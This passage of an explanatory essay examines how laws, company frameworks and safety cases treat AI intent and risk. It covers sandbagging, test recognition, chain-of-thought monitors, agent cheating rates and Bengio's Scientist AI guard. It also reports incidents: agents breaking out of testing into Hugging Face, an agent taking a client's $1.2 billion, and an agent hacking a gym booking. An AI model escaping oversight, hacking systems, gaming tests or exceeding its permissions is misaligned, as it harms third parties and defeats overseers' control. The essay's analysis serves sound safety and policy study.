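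The EU Code would be more likely to cover such cases. Companies that sign it must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's role, even if there was no deception or injury. In a later report, they must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs and failed safeguards behind them, but they do not have to determine what the model intended.

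### Capabilities and propensities in the EU Code

The Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most powerful models to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. The 14 capabilities include attacking computer systems, planning over long periods and evading human oversight. The 10 propensities include misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance. A third list covers 13 circumstances, including access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users.

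The ability to evade oversight therefore counts as a capability even if a model has never used it. A model with modest abilities can still add to risk through its propensities. The drafters put "goal-pursuing" and "power-seeking" in quotation marks, apparently to avoid taking a position on whether a model literally pursues or seeks anything.

The Code's most useful entry for a case like the bank's is "lawlessness", which means acting without "reasonable regard" for the legal duties that a person in the model's position would have, or for other people's legally protected interests. Like SB 53, this definition compares the model with a human, but reasonable regard is an objective standard. The agent that took a client's $1.2 billion failed to give the client's interests reasonable regard whether it planned to return the money, had convinced itself that the money was the bank's, or never considered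 the matter.

A model's propensities matter only if the model is within the Code's scope, which depends on capability. The AI Act's obligations for "systemic risk" cover models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A small model with alarming propensities could fall below this threshold. The experts who led the Code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered, but in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years.

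The Code also requires more than weak capabilities as evidence of safety. A developer can skip outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on the relevant capability tests, apart from trivial differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its propensities, tools or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

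### Thresholds in the companies' own frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Google DeepMind issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. All three set their main thresholds by capability.

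| Framework | What the thresholds concern | Where the model's dispositions matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | In arguing that safeguards are sufficient |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, and the ability to undermine human control | Mostly after a model reaches a threshold, in choosing safeguards |
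| Anthropic | Weapons, automated AI research, opportunities for sabotage | In regular risk reports, which weigh evidence about alignment |

Testers have a practical reason to start with capability. They can tell a model to do a dangerous task as well as it can, give it good tools, and see how far it gets. No comparable instruction would show testers how the model will behave when nobody is testing it.

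Google DeepMind has applied this approach even to misalignment. Its framework has included exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches these levels when it can understand its situation and get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control, whether or not it has shown any intent to do so. For the lower level, the framework proposes an automatic monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. The monitor works only while the model has to write down the reasoning that a harmful plan would need, and AISI's measurements of December 2026 suggest that recent models have less need to write their reasoning down.

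OpenAI's framework gives dispositions a more direct role. The company can argue that a model is safe from misalignment because it cannot cause severe harm on its own. It can also rely on evidence that the model consistently applies human values or follows instructions, even in unfamiliar situations, or on oversight that would catch misbehavior. These options closely match the main kinds of safety case.

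### Inability and trustworthiness

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). The paper distinguishes arguments based on inability, control, trustworthiness and advice from credible AI systems.

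An argument from inability might go like this:

1. To cause a particular harm, a model would have to be able to do certain things, such as find an unknown flaw in a bank's software.
2. In tests, the model could not do them, even with good tools and expert help.
3. The tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it.
4. So the model cannot cause the harm.

The argument does not depend on the model's intent, so it appeals to people who disagree about machine intent. It also applies to misuse, because a criminal cannot use a model to do something it is unable to do.

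The argument weakens as models improve. Premise 2 becomes false once a model can find such flaws, and no amount of testing will then restore the conclusion. Premise 3 also becomes less secure, because a capable model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that submits a worse answer because a perfect score would look suspicious is doing something similar. The argument therefore depends on the model's dispositions as well as its capability.

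The EU Code includes measures meant to protect premise 3. Signatories must use methods that minimise the risk of deception during tests, and give testers suitable access to chains of thought and to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives 20 business days as a reasonable minimum for most such tests. These measures can make sandbagging harder, but they can't rule it out.

An argument from trustworthiness accepts that the model could cause the harm and relies on evidence that it won't:

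1. In tests that resemble real use, the model does the harmful thing at no more than a certain rate.
2. The model will behave in real use as it did in the tests.
3. So the rate in real use will be acceptably low.

Premise 1 requires an enormous number of tests when the harm is serious. If the true rate of harmful acts is *p* per test, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million tests without a single harmful act. Few evaluations of agents on long, realistic tasks come close to that number.

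Premise 2 is even harder to support. AISI's researchers could not tell whether the newest Claude models were better behaved than Mythos 5 or merely better at detecting tests. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because a model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise the next. Evidence from real use is better, but developers get most of it after deployment.

Arguments from control rely on permissions, monitors and people to stop the model even if it tries to cause harm. They can cover some cases where a model is capable of causing harm but has not been shown to be trustworthy. They assume, however, that the model cannot defeat the safeguards. Like other claims about inability, this assumption must be tested again whenever a model improves.

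### Better behaved and more dangerous

Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and its greatest alignment-related risk. The company could no longer base its case for safety mainly on the model's inability to cause harm. In its April 2026 assessment, Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, but higher than for its previous models.

The assessment had to combine evidence about the model's conduct, its abilities and the company's safeguards, and some of that evidence was imperfect. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's chain of thought to the automatic grader in about 8 per cent of its reinforcement-learning episodes. A model rewarded for its written reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, so the error made a reassuring chain of thought weaker evidence that the model was trustworthy.

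The idea that a better-behaved model can be more dangerous is easier to see with numbers. Expected harm over a year is roughly

rate of harmful acts per task × number of tasks × average damage per harmful act

Suppose a new model commits harmful acts at a tenth of its predecessor's rate. Because it is more reliable, people use it for four times as many tasks and give it five times as much authority, so each harmful act does five times the damage. The combined increase in use and authority is twentyfold. In a more extreme case, each grows twentyfold on its own.

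| | Old model | New model, use × authority up 20 times | New model, each up 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful acts per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 4 million | 20 million |
| Average damage per harmful act | $1,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Harmful acts per year | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| Expected damage per year | $100,000 | $200,000 | $4 million |

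In the middle column, the number of harmful acts falls by more than half, but the expected damage doubles. Anyone who counted only incidents would think that things were improving. When use and authority each grow twentyfold, the expected damage is 40 times what it was, even though the model is one-tenth as likely to act harmfully on each task.

The invented figures leave out the benefits, which might grow faster than the damage. They also cover only average damage, although the main worry about a powerful model is a single disaster. But the example helps explain why a good alignment score can't replace a limit on authority. The rate of harmful acts is hard to measure and harder to reduce, but a company can already cap the damage from any one act by limiting what its agents may delete, spend or send without approval.

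### Measuring what models tend to do

The rate in the table's first row is a propensity, which testers can estimate without deciding whether a model means anything by its behaviour. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. The highest rates were 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

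People can use these figures whether they think the systems are mindless or scheming, since in either case they would not want to give a company's accounts to an agent that cheats in half its runs. The figures for the two Google models differ by a factor of almost eight, so knowing who developed a model is a poor substitute for testing it.

A cheating rate only measures how often a model cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios. Developers may train their models on similar tasks once the tracker is well known, as seems to have happened with the blackmail scenarios of 2025. Models may also behave better because they recognise a test, as OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra usually did in AISI's exercises. The ranking is probably more reliable than the individual figures, unless some models are much better than others at recognising tests.

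AISI's *Propensity Inference* (2026) investigated what such rates depend on. Researchers tested 23 language models in 11 environments where a model could do something its operators had not authorized, and varied 12 features of the situations. Six were strategic, such as a conflict between the model's goal and its operators' wishes, and should matter to a system pursuing a goal. The other six should make little difference to such a system.

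Strategic and non-strategic features explained the models' behaviour about equally well, so the misbehaviour did not look purely like the product of a plan or purely like an accident of presentation. The researchers found no sign that strategic features became more important overall in more capable models, but found some evidence of growing sensitivity to conflicts between goals.

This gives some support both to people who see aims in the models' behaviour and to people who see fragile habits. More immediately for risk assessment, a single figure for a model's propensity can be misleading. If apparently irrelevant details account for much of the model's behaviour, a developer needs rates from many versions of a situation and should consider the worst rate as well as the average.

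Expected harm depends on three numbers: how often a model misbehaves, how many tasks it performs and how much authority its users give it. Even a perfect propensity test would measure only the first. The developer or its customers have records of the other two. The EU Code lists the number of users and access to tools as sources of risk alongside propensities, so a company that follows it has reason to consider all three together. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and to state a model's intended uses, but it does not specifically require them to publish any of the three numbers.

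## Can an AI system be built to have no intent?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train an AI system that has no aims. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call this system Scientist AI and attribute unwanted aims to two standard training methods. Imitating human text can teach a model human drives, and rewarding a model for results can teach it to pursue whatever earns the reward.

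Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to a system). Their proposed Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its affordances would be restricted.

### How Scientist AI would work

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with calibrated probabilities. When probabilities are calibrated, about 70 per cent of the statements rated 70 per cent likely turn out to be true.

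Each theory starts with some weight, and gains weight if it explains the data better than its rivals. To answer a question, the system averages the theories' predictions according to their weights. Suppose an agent is about to delete a shop's database. The evidence gives a weight of 0.95 to the theory that this is a test copy, and 0.05 to the theory that it is the live one. Deleting a test copy harms nobody, and deleting the live database certainly harms the customers:

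P(harm) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

A system that relied only on the likeliest theory would report no danger at all.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a training process that would begin with rewriting the data. Developers would record a statement as fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or something proven. They would record everything else as a claim, along with who made it. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would be recorded as a statement made on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025. An ordinary language model learns to continue such text as its author would, and may pick up the author's aims. Scientist AI would instead have to explain why somebody wrote the text, and estimate separately whether it is true.

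A component called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability of any statement. A second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to assess, much as a proof sketch can make a conjecture easier to judge. If the Explainer proposes misleading arguments, they do little harm provided the Predictor judges each step neutrally.

The most important rule is that nothing in training may reward the Predictor for what its answers bring about, a property the researchers call consequence invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a Brazil footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the game. To rule this out, developers would train the Predictor on a fixed set of past records. They also could not choose between two saved copies based on how well each copy's answers had worked out in use. The Predictor could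 still forecast the effects of its own answers, since predicting an outcome doesn't require preferring it. If the method works, the Predictor never gives an answer to bring about an outcome, so it has no intent under the causal definition.

### Guarding other systems

Bengio's team proposes using the system for scientific research and as a guard for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guard estimates the chance that the action would cause harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. With a limit of 1 per cent, the software would block the deletion above. In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real and carried on. With that limit, a guard that made the same estimate would have stopped it.

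The guard can also check the Predictor's own answers. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the answer.

The 2026 version compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer, *p*₁, with the chance if it does not, *p*₀. It withholds the answer if

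ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] ≥ α

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of harm, and α is the limit. If α is ln 2, or about 0.69, the rule blocks anything that at least doubles the odds. Applied to an agent's actions, with invented figures, it would work like this:

| Proposed action | Chance of harm without it | Chance of harm with it | Left side of the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
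| Delete the database | 0.1% | 5% | 3.96 | Block |
| Read one customer's order | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.10 | Allow |
| Restart a failing server | 30% | 40% | 0.44 | Allow |

Restarting the server raises the risk of harm by 10 percentage points, about twice as much as deleting the database, but the rule allows it because harm was already likely. A designer who cares about the total amount of harm would need a second limit. The rule also depends on doing nothing being safe, which is not true for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

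Small risks also add up. If each of 500 commands carries an independent 0.1 per cent chance of harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 39 per cent. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole deployment, but don't say how to divide it among individual decisions. They also don't consider attacks on the guard, so their argument doesn't cover an agent that searches for actions whose danger the guard underestimates.

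### What LawZero has shown

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guard that companies could attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

LawZero's main result so far is the mathematical argument in the 2026 paper, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument covers the danger that training accidentally produces a Predictor that causes serious harm despite the guard. It puts a ceiling on the probability of this:

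P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones that fit the training target about equally well, at the level of fit where that share is largest. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The multiplication is sound, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

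The researchers argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Suppose serious harm would occur only if the guard for a mental-health chatbot passed 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

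If the errors are not independent, however, the share could be far larger. A Predictor that underestimates the harm of gradual influence might make all 10,000 errors for that reason. If one Predictor in 1,000 had this blind spot, *R* would be at least about one in 1,000, and the ceiling would offer little reassurance. According to the paper's appendix, the rarity can disappear if harmful errors coincide with common kinds of error. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

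The 2026 paper reports no experiments on a trained Predictor, and it gives requirements for rewriting the data but no finished method. LawZero has published experiments on whether language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families could identify which sentence the disturbance affected, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use one of these disturbances in training, so a model might learn to detect that it is being trained. That possibility is a reason to worry about ordinary models, but the experiments did not test Scientist AI. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

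The safety argument also depends on the Predictor starting from random settings, not from an existing language model. A guard that LawZero adapted from a commercial model could be useful, but it might inherit aims from that model, and the argument would not apply to it.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program can turn a question-answering system into an agent. The program lists possible actions, queries the system for how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carries out the most promising, feeds the result back to the system and repeats. Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion themselves and warn that a bad actor could use it. They propose to prevent it with technical guardrails, security around the system, and law.

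The 2026 paper proposes putting a legitimate agent's goal in the surrounding software, where people can read it. This is an advantage over a goal hidden in billions of parameters, but a readable goal can still lead to unwelcome means. If Russell's coffee robot used an honest Predictor to evaluate its options, the best chance of success would come from disabling the person who might switch the robot off. A program that chose the most promising option would therefore disable that person. The Predictor would have no intent, but the whole system would have it under the behavioural definition. The system's safety would depend on the guard, which could use the same Predictor to check whether an option would hurt anybody.

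A second objection is that people will want agents anyway. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a "tool" like Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A tool needs a person to read its advice, make a decision and act.
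2. People are slow and expensive, so a system that acts for itself is worth more to its users.
3. An agent can also choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to spend time on, so it learns faster.
4. So agents will outcompete tools in both usefulness and intelligence.

Google's data centres illustrate the second premise. DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which staff applied by hand. The staff found this too much work, and by 2018 the system was controlling the cooling itself, under their supervision.

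A guard partly avoids this objection, because companies can buy it to use with their agents. It may make agents more valuable, since a customer might trust a guarded agent with a task that would otherwise need human approval. But every check takes time and computing power, and a company in a hurry can raise the limit or switch the guard off.

The third premise is harder to answer. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilities can guide the choice of experiments without an agent trained by reinforcement learning. For example, a program could pick the experiment whose result would best distinguish between two theories. This answers the claim that only an agent can choose experiments well, but it doesn't show that a Predictor will keep up with an agent that learns as it goes if the Predictor can learn from results only through a new training run.

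### Forecasts that affect what they forecast

Suppose people trust Scientist AI and ask it how likely a bank is to fail this month. If it answers 5 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance is 5 per cent, but if it answers 90 per cent, they withdraw their money and the chance becomes 90 per cent. Both answers are accurate, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one to give. A system rewarded for forecasts that come true might learn to prefer whichever outcome it can bring about most reliably.

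LawZero proposes asking the Predictor only hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if the system answered 90 per cent, and how likely if it answered 5 per cent. Training never rewards the Predictor for which answer is chosen. The surrounding software chooses by a written rule, which might be to give the answer with less predicted harm, here 5 per cent. The system would still influence whether the bank survives, but it would follow a preference that people had written down and could dispute.

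This depends on the Predictor answering hypothetical questions accurately, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The 2025 paper suggests another solution, which is to ask what would happen in a world where Scientist AI did not exist or had no effect. That removes the feedback, but a depositor wants to know what will happen to the real bank after everyone has seen the forecast.

### What an inspector could check

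A regulator could ask how a developer built a system instead of what goals the finished system has. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that consequence invariance is hard to test by asking a Predictor questions, but many of the choices meant to ensure it leave records.

| Feature | What an inspector would look for |
|---|---|
| Training method | Any reward based on users' approval or on events after an answer; how the developer chose between saved copies |
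| Starting point | Random settings, or an existing model that may already have aims |
| Training data | Claims recorded as claims, with their sources |
| Memory | Any store that the Predictor can write to and that survives from one question to the next |
| Surrounding software | Written goals, loops that turn answers into actions, and the guard's limit |
| Tools and permissions | Accounts, internet access, and power to spend money or delete data |

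Two inspectors with the same records should mostly agree on these points, even if they disagree about whether machines can have intentions. They would need the actual code and logs, because a developer's description of its own training can be wrong. Anthropic, for instance, exposed a model's chain of thought to its grader by mistake. They would also have to inspect the system again after changes, since anyone with access can add a loop or a password in minutes.

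Food inspectors use a similar method. They check that a dairy heated its milk to 72°C for 15 seconds rather than search every bottle for bacteria. This works because long experience has shown that the heat kills the bacteria. Nobody has yet shown that consequence-invariant training prevents hidden aims, so an inspector who confirmed that a developer had used it still couldn't conclude that the system has no hidden aims.

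The 2026 paper proposes tests that could supply some of the missing evidence. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starts, then search for dangerous ones among those that fit the training target about equally well. Finding many would disprove the claim that such Predictors are rare, but the paper acknowledges that finding none would not prove it. Memory limits and permissions need less of this evidence, because a system without a password to the bank's accounts can't use one, whatever it learned in training.

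## Who answers for harm when the machine has no intent?

In Australia, a man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else from the class, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A friend who did the same might be guilty of a crime, but the agent can't be because it is not a legal person. The man may never have thought of hacking, and the agent's developer had probably never heard of the gym. Nobody involved may have had the guilty mind that some forms of liability require. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

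Someone who deliberately uses an AI agent to attack a target is as guilty as if they had used any other tool, and much of civil law requires only carelessness. This narrows the gap in liability to cases where a law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness and no human planned the harm.

### Reasonable care or attributed intent

Ayres and Balkin argue that because AI has no intentions, the law should judge the people who design, deploy and use it by objective standards. One of their examples is copyright. An American court can award up to $150,000 for each work infringed wilfully, but in their view a language model that reproduces a novel cannot infringe wilfully. They would ask whether the company took reasonable steps to prevent copying, such as filters that block output matching long passages of the training text. Only a company that had taken such steps could claim fair use, which permits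 some unlicensed copying.

Ayres and Balkin defend this lower bar by pointing to why the law considers states of mind. A speaker who had to pay for every honest mistake might keep quiet, so American law protects some honest mistakes. A program has no freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence. But the people behind it do have freedom to protect, so the argument is stronger for damages than for prison. If reasonable care replaced intent in a hacking statute, an engineer could go to jail over a careless network setting. The two applications Ayres and Balkin work through, defamation and copyright, are both civil.

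In *The Phantom Agent*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay argue that intent in law has never been a description of anyone's inner experience. Courts have enforced a contract against a man who said he had signed it as a joke, and they convict companies, which have no minds. So a court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and attribute it to the company behind the agent, without making the agent a person. Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to do this. The last column applies the factors to the Hugging Face break-in.

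| Factor | What favours treating the conduct as intentional | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses its own means without real-time human control | Strong, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing the objective | Strong, since they got past a barrier and then broke into another company |
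| Inducement of reliance | Its design leads people to trust it or grow attached to it | Absent, since the agents were not serving anyone who relied on them |
| Opacity | Even its makers cannot reconstruct why it acted | Partial, since OpenAI could at least report what the agents were looking for |
| Deployment context | The field is high-risk or the users are vulnerable | Arguable, since no vulnerable users were involved but the task was hacking |

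Gervais and Nay set no weights or threshold, so two judges could fill in the table identically and still disagree. They do want the answer to vary with the area of law, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a suit for damages but not in a criminal trial.

They present Ayres and Balkin as deniers of machine intent, but Ayres and Balkin would also have the law presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions. This makes the two proposals closer than they appear. They differ in practice when a company has been careful. If OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and its agents had broken out anyway, a reasonable-care standard would clear the company. Attribution could still hold it liable, as an employer is liable for an employee's wrong on the job, however well it chose and trained the employee.

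Anthropic's intrusions show a weakness in attributing a model's state of mind to its developer. Leaving a network open by mistake is just as careless whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation or talked itself into believing it. But under a law that requires knowledge, a court that attributed the model's state of mind to Anthropic would have to decide what the model knew, and Anthropic's own investigators changed their minds about that. The five factors don't help much, because they measure purposeful behaviour more than knowledge.

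### Whose intent does a hacking law require?

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). One provision makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. Another covers a person who intentionally gains such access and recklessly causes damage. *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), argues that the second provision could fit a company that disables the safeguards on a model built to exploit software flaws and leaves it a route to the internet.

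Their theory also has a gap, because that provision covers reckless damage only if someone intended the access. OpenAI's staff may have been reckless about whether the agents could get out, but no public evidence suggests that they meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

The precedents don't resolve the lack of intent either, because each involves a deliberate human act that caused unintended damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. Morris meant the program to enter other people's machines, though he did not want the damage it caused. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 civil case in which a remote software update that Porsche sent on purpose caused unintended damage to a car.

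A programmer's blog post, mortoray's *Why aren’t AI companies being charged for hacking?* (2026), argues that intent carries over, so someone who sets out to hack one system and ends up in another is still guilty. That reasoning holds for a burglar who breaks into the wrong house, but OpenAI's agents began with a task on test systems that the company was entitled to attack, so there was no unlawful intent to carry over. The post also argues that companies choose their training material, rewards and tools, and therefore intend what follows. Those choices show that a company wanted a model that could hack, which is lawful, but not that it wanted this particular hack.

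Charging the company instead of its staff raises the same problem. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* ("scienter" is the legal term for guilty knowledge) explains that corporate criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees.

British law reaches a similar result. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a person who intends to secure access to a program or data and knows that the access is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that anyone in the OpenAI case had that intent. Its *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap in the law, namely whether it should be an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. Section 3 of the Act does cover recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the person knows that their act is unauthorised.

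No criminal charges against the companies over the 2026 intrusions were publicly known by early December. In June, before the incidents came to light, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Such an order can change which cases prosecutors take up, but not what they have to prove.

Gervais and Nay would have prosecutors look at the decision to deploy a system instead of the moment of harm. A company that releases a powerful agent into a risky setting, knowing that such agents work around obstacles to reach their goals, may be reckless even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. If it avoids testing because it would rather not know, a court might treat it as if it had known. Legislatures could also create endangerment offences, which punish people for creating an unjustifiable risk whether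 or not harm follows. Such an offence could fill the British gap, but Gervais and Nay warn that a broad one would deter useful work, and they want criminal law to remain a backstop.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to relax a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. The record helps a company that responded sensibly to the danger it identified. If the company went ahead regardless, the same record can be the best evidence for the prosecution, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

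### Civil suits and the autonomy defence

Many critics think it is clear who is responsible. The economist John Quiggin and the computer scientist Cal Newport both hold the companies responsible. Newport calls OpenAI's testing negligent and, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, compares it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

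Civil courts are now hearing versions of this argument. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from unauthorised access and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Hugging Face is not a party, and its chief executive has no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

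LASST relies on AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. Without such a law, a company could argue that its AI's independent act broke the causal chain between the company's conduct and the harm, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame someone else.

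AB 316 bars OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted on their own, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. The California hacking statute that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking covers a person who accesses a computer "knowingly and without permission". Gervais and Nay's proposal could decide such a case. If a court treated what the agents knew as OpenAI's knowledge, it would be much easier for LASST to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. If only the staff's knowledge counts, OpenAI's best argument is that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

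California's own suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, mostly avoids this problem. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing, and neither claim depends on what the agents intended. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

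The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Only the incidents that happened before July, and that OpenAI knew or should have known about, help prove that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab faces. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak defence to a charge of carelessness. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for having no working radios to warn them of a storm, even though most other tugs had none either.

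The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on what counts as a violation. California is seeking $2,500 per violation. The total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, but $2.5 billion if each of a million misled users did.

### A bill that removes fault as well

Under AB 316, a plaintiff who sues for negligence must still show that the company was careless. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a July 2026 model bill for state legislatures, would drop that requirement for the worst harms. It would impose strict liability, which means a developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives.

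The bill would also let a judge decide a case without ruling on whether the model had intent. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, or that it "possessed characteristics of intelligence, understanding, or intent". It also could not escape liability by arguing that nobody intended the harm, because liability attaches "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent".

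It covers only developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ calculations in a training run, and only when a model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and damage can add up over a year. Nothing reported about the Hugging Face break-in comes close to these thresholds, and the man with the gym class is not covered at all. Existing law would still apply to both.

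Every developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full amount and could then recover shares from the others. A developer could not use a contract to shift its liability to customers. Independent businesses that only use the model would not be liable under the act. This protects a small firm that can't inspect what it buys, but it also protects a bank that carelessly gives an agent power over every account. The bank could still be liable under other laws, but the act itself gives it no reason to limit what the agent may do.

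### What each rule rewards

Suppose a developer plans to test a model's hacking skills, and an escape would cost other people $100 million. The chance of an escape is 10 per cent with no isolation, 2 per cent with basic isolation, and 1 per cent with full isolation and constant human supervision. The table is based on these invented figures and on the assumptions that the developer can pay for any damage and that courts make no mistakes.

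| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected cost under negligence | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Basic isolation | $1 million | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Full isolation | $4 million | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million |

Basic isolation is reasonable care here because it costs $1 million and prevents $8 million of expected harm, while full isolation would cost another $3 million and prevent only $1 million more. If the agents escape despite basic isolation, the developer owes nothing under negligence but must pay for the harm under strict liability. The developer chooses basic isolation under either rule, so a stricter rule doesn't automatically produce more care.

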